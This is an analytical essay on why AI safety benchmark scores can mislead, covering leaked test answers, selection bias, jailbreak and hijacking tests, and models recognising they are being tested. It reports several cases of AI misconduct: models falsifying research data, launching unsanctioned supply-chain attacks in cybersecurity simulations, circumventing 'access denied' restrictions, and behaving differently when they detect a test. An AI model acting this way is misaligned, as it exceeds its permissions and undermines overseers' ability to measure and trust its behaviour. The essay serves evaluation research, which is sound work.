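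Desai and colleagues later found the same problem with accuracy on the bias test BBQ, which supports part of the argument. But newer hallucination scores can differ sharply between equally knowledgeable models, as they did for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, so a score that separates wrong answers from abstentions evidently measures something that accuracy doesn't.

### Old questions and fresh ones

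Test questions and their answers often end up on the public internet, where developers collect training text. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but it has memorized the answers to a fifth of them from its training text. It will score 68% on the test, but it would score 60% on new questions of the same difficulty. Its users will mostly ask new questions.

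ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but OpenAI was concerned that the models might have read about those flaws in training. It built a second version from flaws found in the previous three months, and reports that Astra again scored substantially higher than Sol. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain all of Astra's lead. ExploitBench measures capability, but a developer could check a set of factual questions or known jailbreaks in the same way.

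A test can also become less informative without a leak, because developers keep fixing the failures it reveals. OpenAI's scores on an older set of known hijacking attacks, which it has now retired, rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI also reports that Sol had an attack success rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks. The two tests use different tasks and allow different numbers of attempts, so overfitting doesn't explain the whole gap. But buyers could learn little from the perfect score about how well Sol would resist other attacks.

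Fresh questions can instead understate an older model's robustness if they were chosen because that model failed them. Suppose two equally robust models each fail a random 10% of 1,000 attacks. If a tester keeps only the 100 attacks that beat the older model, that model will resist none of them, while the newer one will resist about 90. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks aimed at earlier models, and acknowledges that this is why those models do badly on them.

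OpenAI's hallucination test has a similar bias. It consists of conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, and the company warns that error rates on it are much higher than in ordinary use. Astra makes substantially fewer errors on the test than Sol, but the comparison is biased against any model that supplied some of the conversations.

### Recognizing a test

Models sometimes detect tests and may then behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't detect a test and 1% when it does. If it detects one test in ten, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 9.1%. If a later version detects half of the tests, the measured rate will fall to 5.5%, although the model behaves no better in use.

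*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates a model's ability to detect a test from any effect that detection has on its behavior. It also checks whether apparent awareness is only a reaction to the prompt's format. A high rate of awareness therefore doesn't establish that a safety score is wrong.

OpenAI checks a model's written reasoning for awareness of being tested, and advises treating the affected results much like those from a leaked test. One of its checks used 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. Astra and Sol each continued the same tasks in a simulation, while an automated monitor looked for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, which is 53% fewer for Astra. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's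 in 2.8%.

When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that written awareness doesn't explain the improvement. But there were so few flags that the original reduction could be anything from about 30% to 69%, so comparing the two percentages can't reveal a small effect of awareness. The check also misses awareness that never appears in the reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

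Awareness was far more common in tests by Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deception in AI models. Astra showed it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But according to OpenAI, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way, because awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days.

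A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse than it would in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated outside targets more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) gives the rate in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. OpenAI reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) where the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in only 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly.

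Astra often considered that these exercises might be simulated, and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. The results overstate the danger in real use if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, but not if it would also mistake real targets for fake ones. The institute was running further experiments to find out which is the case.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of awareness. He infers from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. That goes further than the evidence, since nobody has established how much awareness changes the model's behavior. Still, a similar score is weaker evidence of good behavior for GPT-6.2 Astra than it was for the earlier model.

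Most of these measurements concern unauthorized actions by AI agents. An attack success rate could have the same problem if a model refuses requests because they resemble a familiar test. The model would then also refuse attackers who copy those requests, but it might not refuse an attacker whose request looks ordinary.

### Do the scores improve together?

If all the scores reflected one underlying trustworthiness, a buyer could use any of them as a guide to the rest. Ren and colleagues' correlations limit how far this was true in 2024. When two measures have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other can be at most:

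ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For TruthfulQA and resistance to GCG, a is 0.812 and b is −0.284, so the highest possible correlation is 0.33. The maximum is 0.30 for human-written jailbreaks and 0.18 for TAP. The actual correlations may well have been negative. A high TruthfulQA score was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would resist jailbreaks.

Paramkusham, Xu and colleagues, and Ramesh and colleagues each changed a model and found that one measure got worse while another barely moved or improved. Perplexity is probably somewhat related to truthfulness through general capability, since TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 0.697 even among base models, but Ramesh and colleagues' results show that this relationship doesn't always hold.

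OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer factual errors than Sol, resists jailbreaks better and refuses fewer harmless requests. It also reports an attack success rate of 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI was working on all of these at once, so the result shows that a developer can improve them together, but not that working on only one would have improved another.

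### Can better testing preserve a score's meaning?

Defenders of these scores can point out that Goodhart's law describes a tendency, which developers know how to resist, for example by keeping part of a test out of training. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, and OpenAI's longer, adaptive tests used attackers very different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on the adaptive tests too, which is evidence that it learned more than how to resist known attacks.

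OpenAI also wrote some tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, a model doing office work runs into a restriction, such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on these tests, though it may have trained on similar situations.

Another method is to test on ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted violations of OpenAI's policies. To check the method, the company simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic and compared the results with what had happened. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. These tests are hard to tell from real use because they start from real conversations, and the conversations were not selected for making an older model fail.

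On the difficult test set, Sol did about as well as earlier models except on gore. The simulation also showed prohibited sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%, differences that did not appear on the test set. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test on many categories, so one of these changes may be due to chance.

How much a new test helps depends on what E is. Fresh questions remove the effect of memorized answers and lucky guesses on the old ones, but not the effect of a habit of refusing or an ability to recognize tests in general, because both carry over to the new questions. Frequent changes also make progress harder to follow, so testers need to run older models on each new version of the test, as OpenAI does. If a developer runs 100 versions of a model on a held-out test and releases the best, the test is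 no longer held out.

Outside evaluators can choose tests that the developer didn't think of or didn't train for. On OpenAI's own alignment tests, Astra behaved clearly better than Sol, and it did not try to attack a forbidden target that OpenAI had planted in a set of very hard cybersecurity tasks. AISI also used hard cybersecurity tasks but found more unauthorized attacks by Astra than by Sol. Both results can be right because the scenarios differed, but a buyer who had seen only OpenAI's results would have expected fewer unauthorized attacks from Astra.
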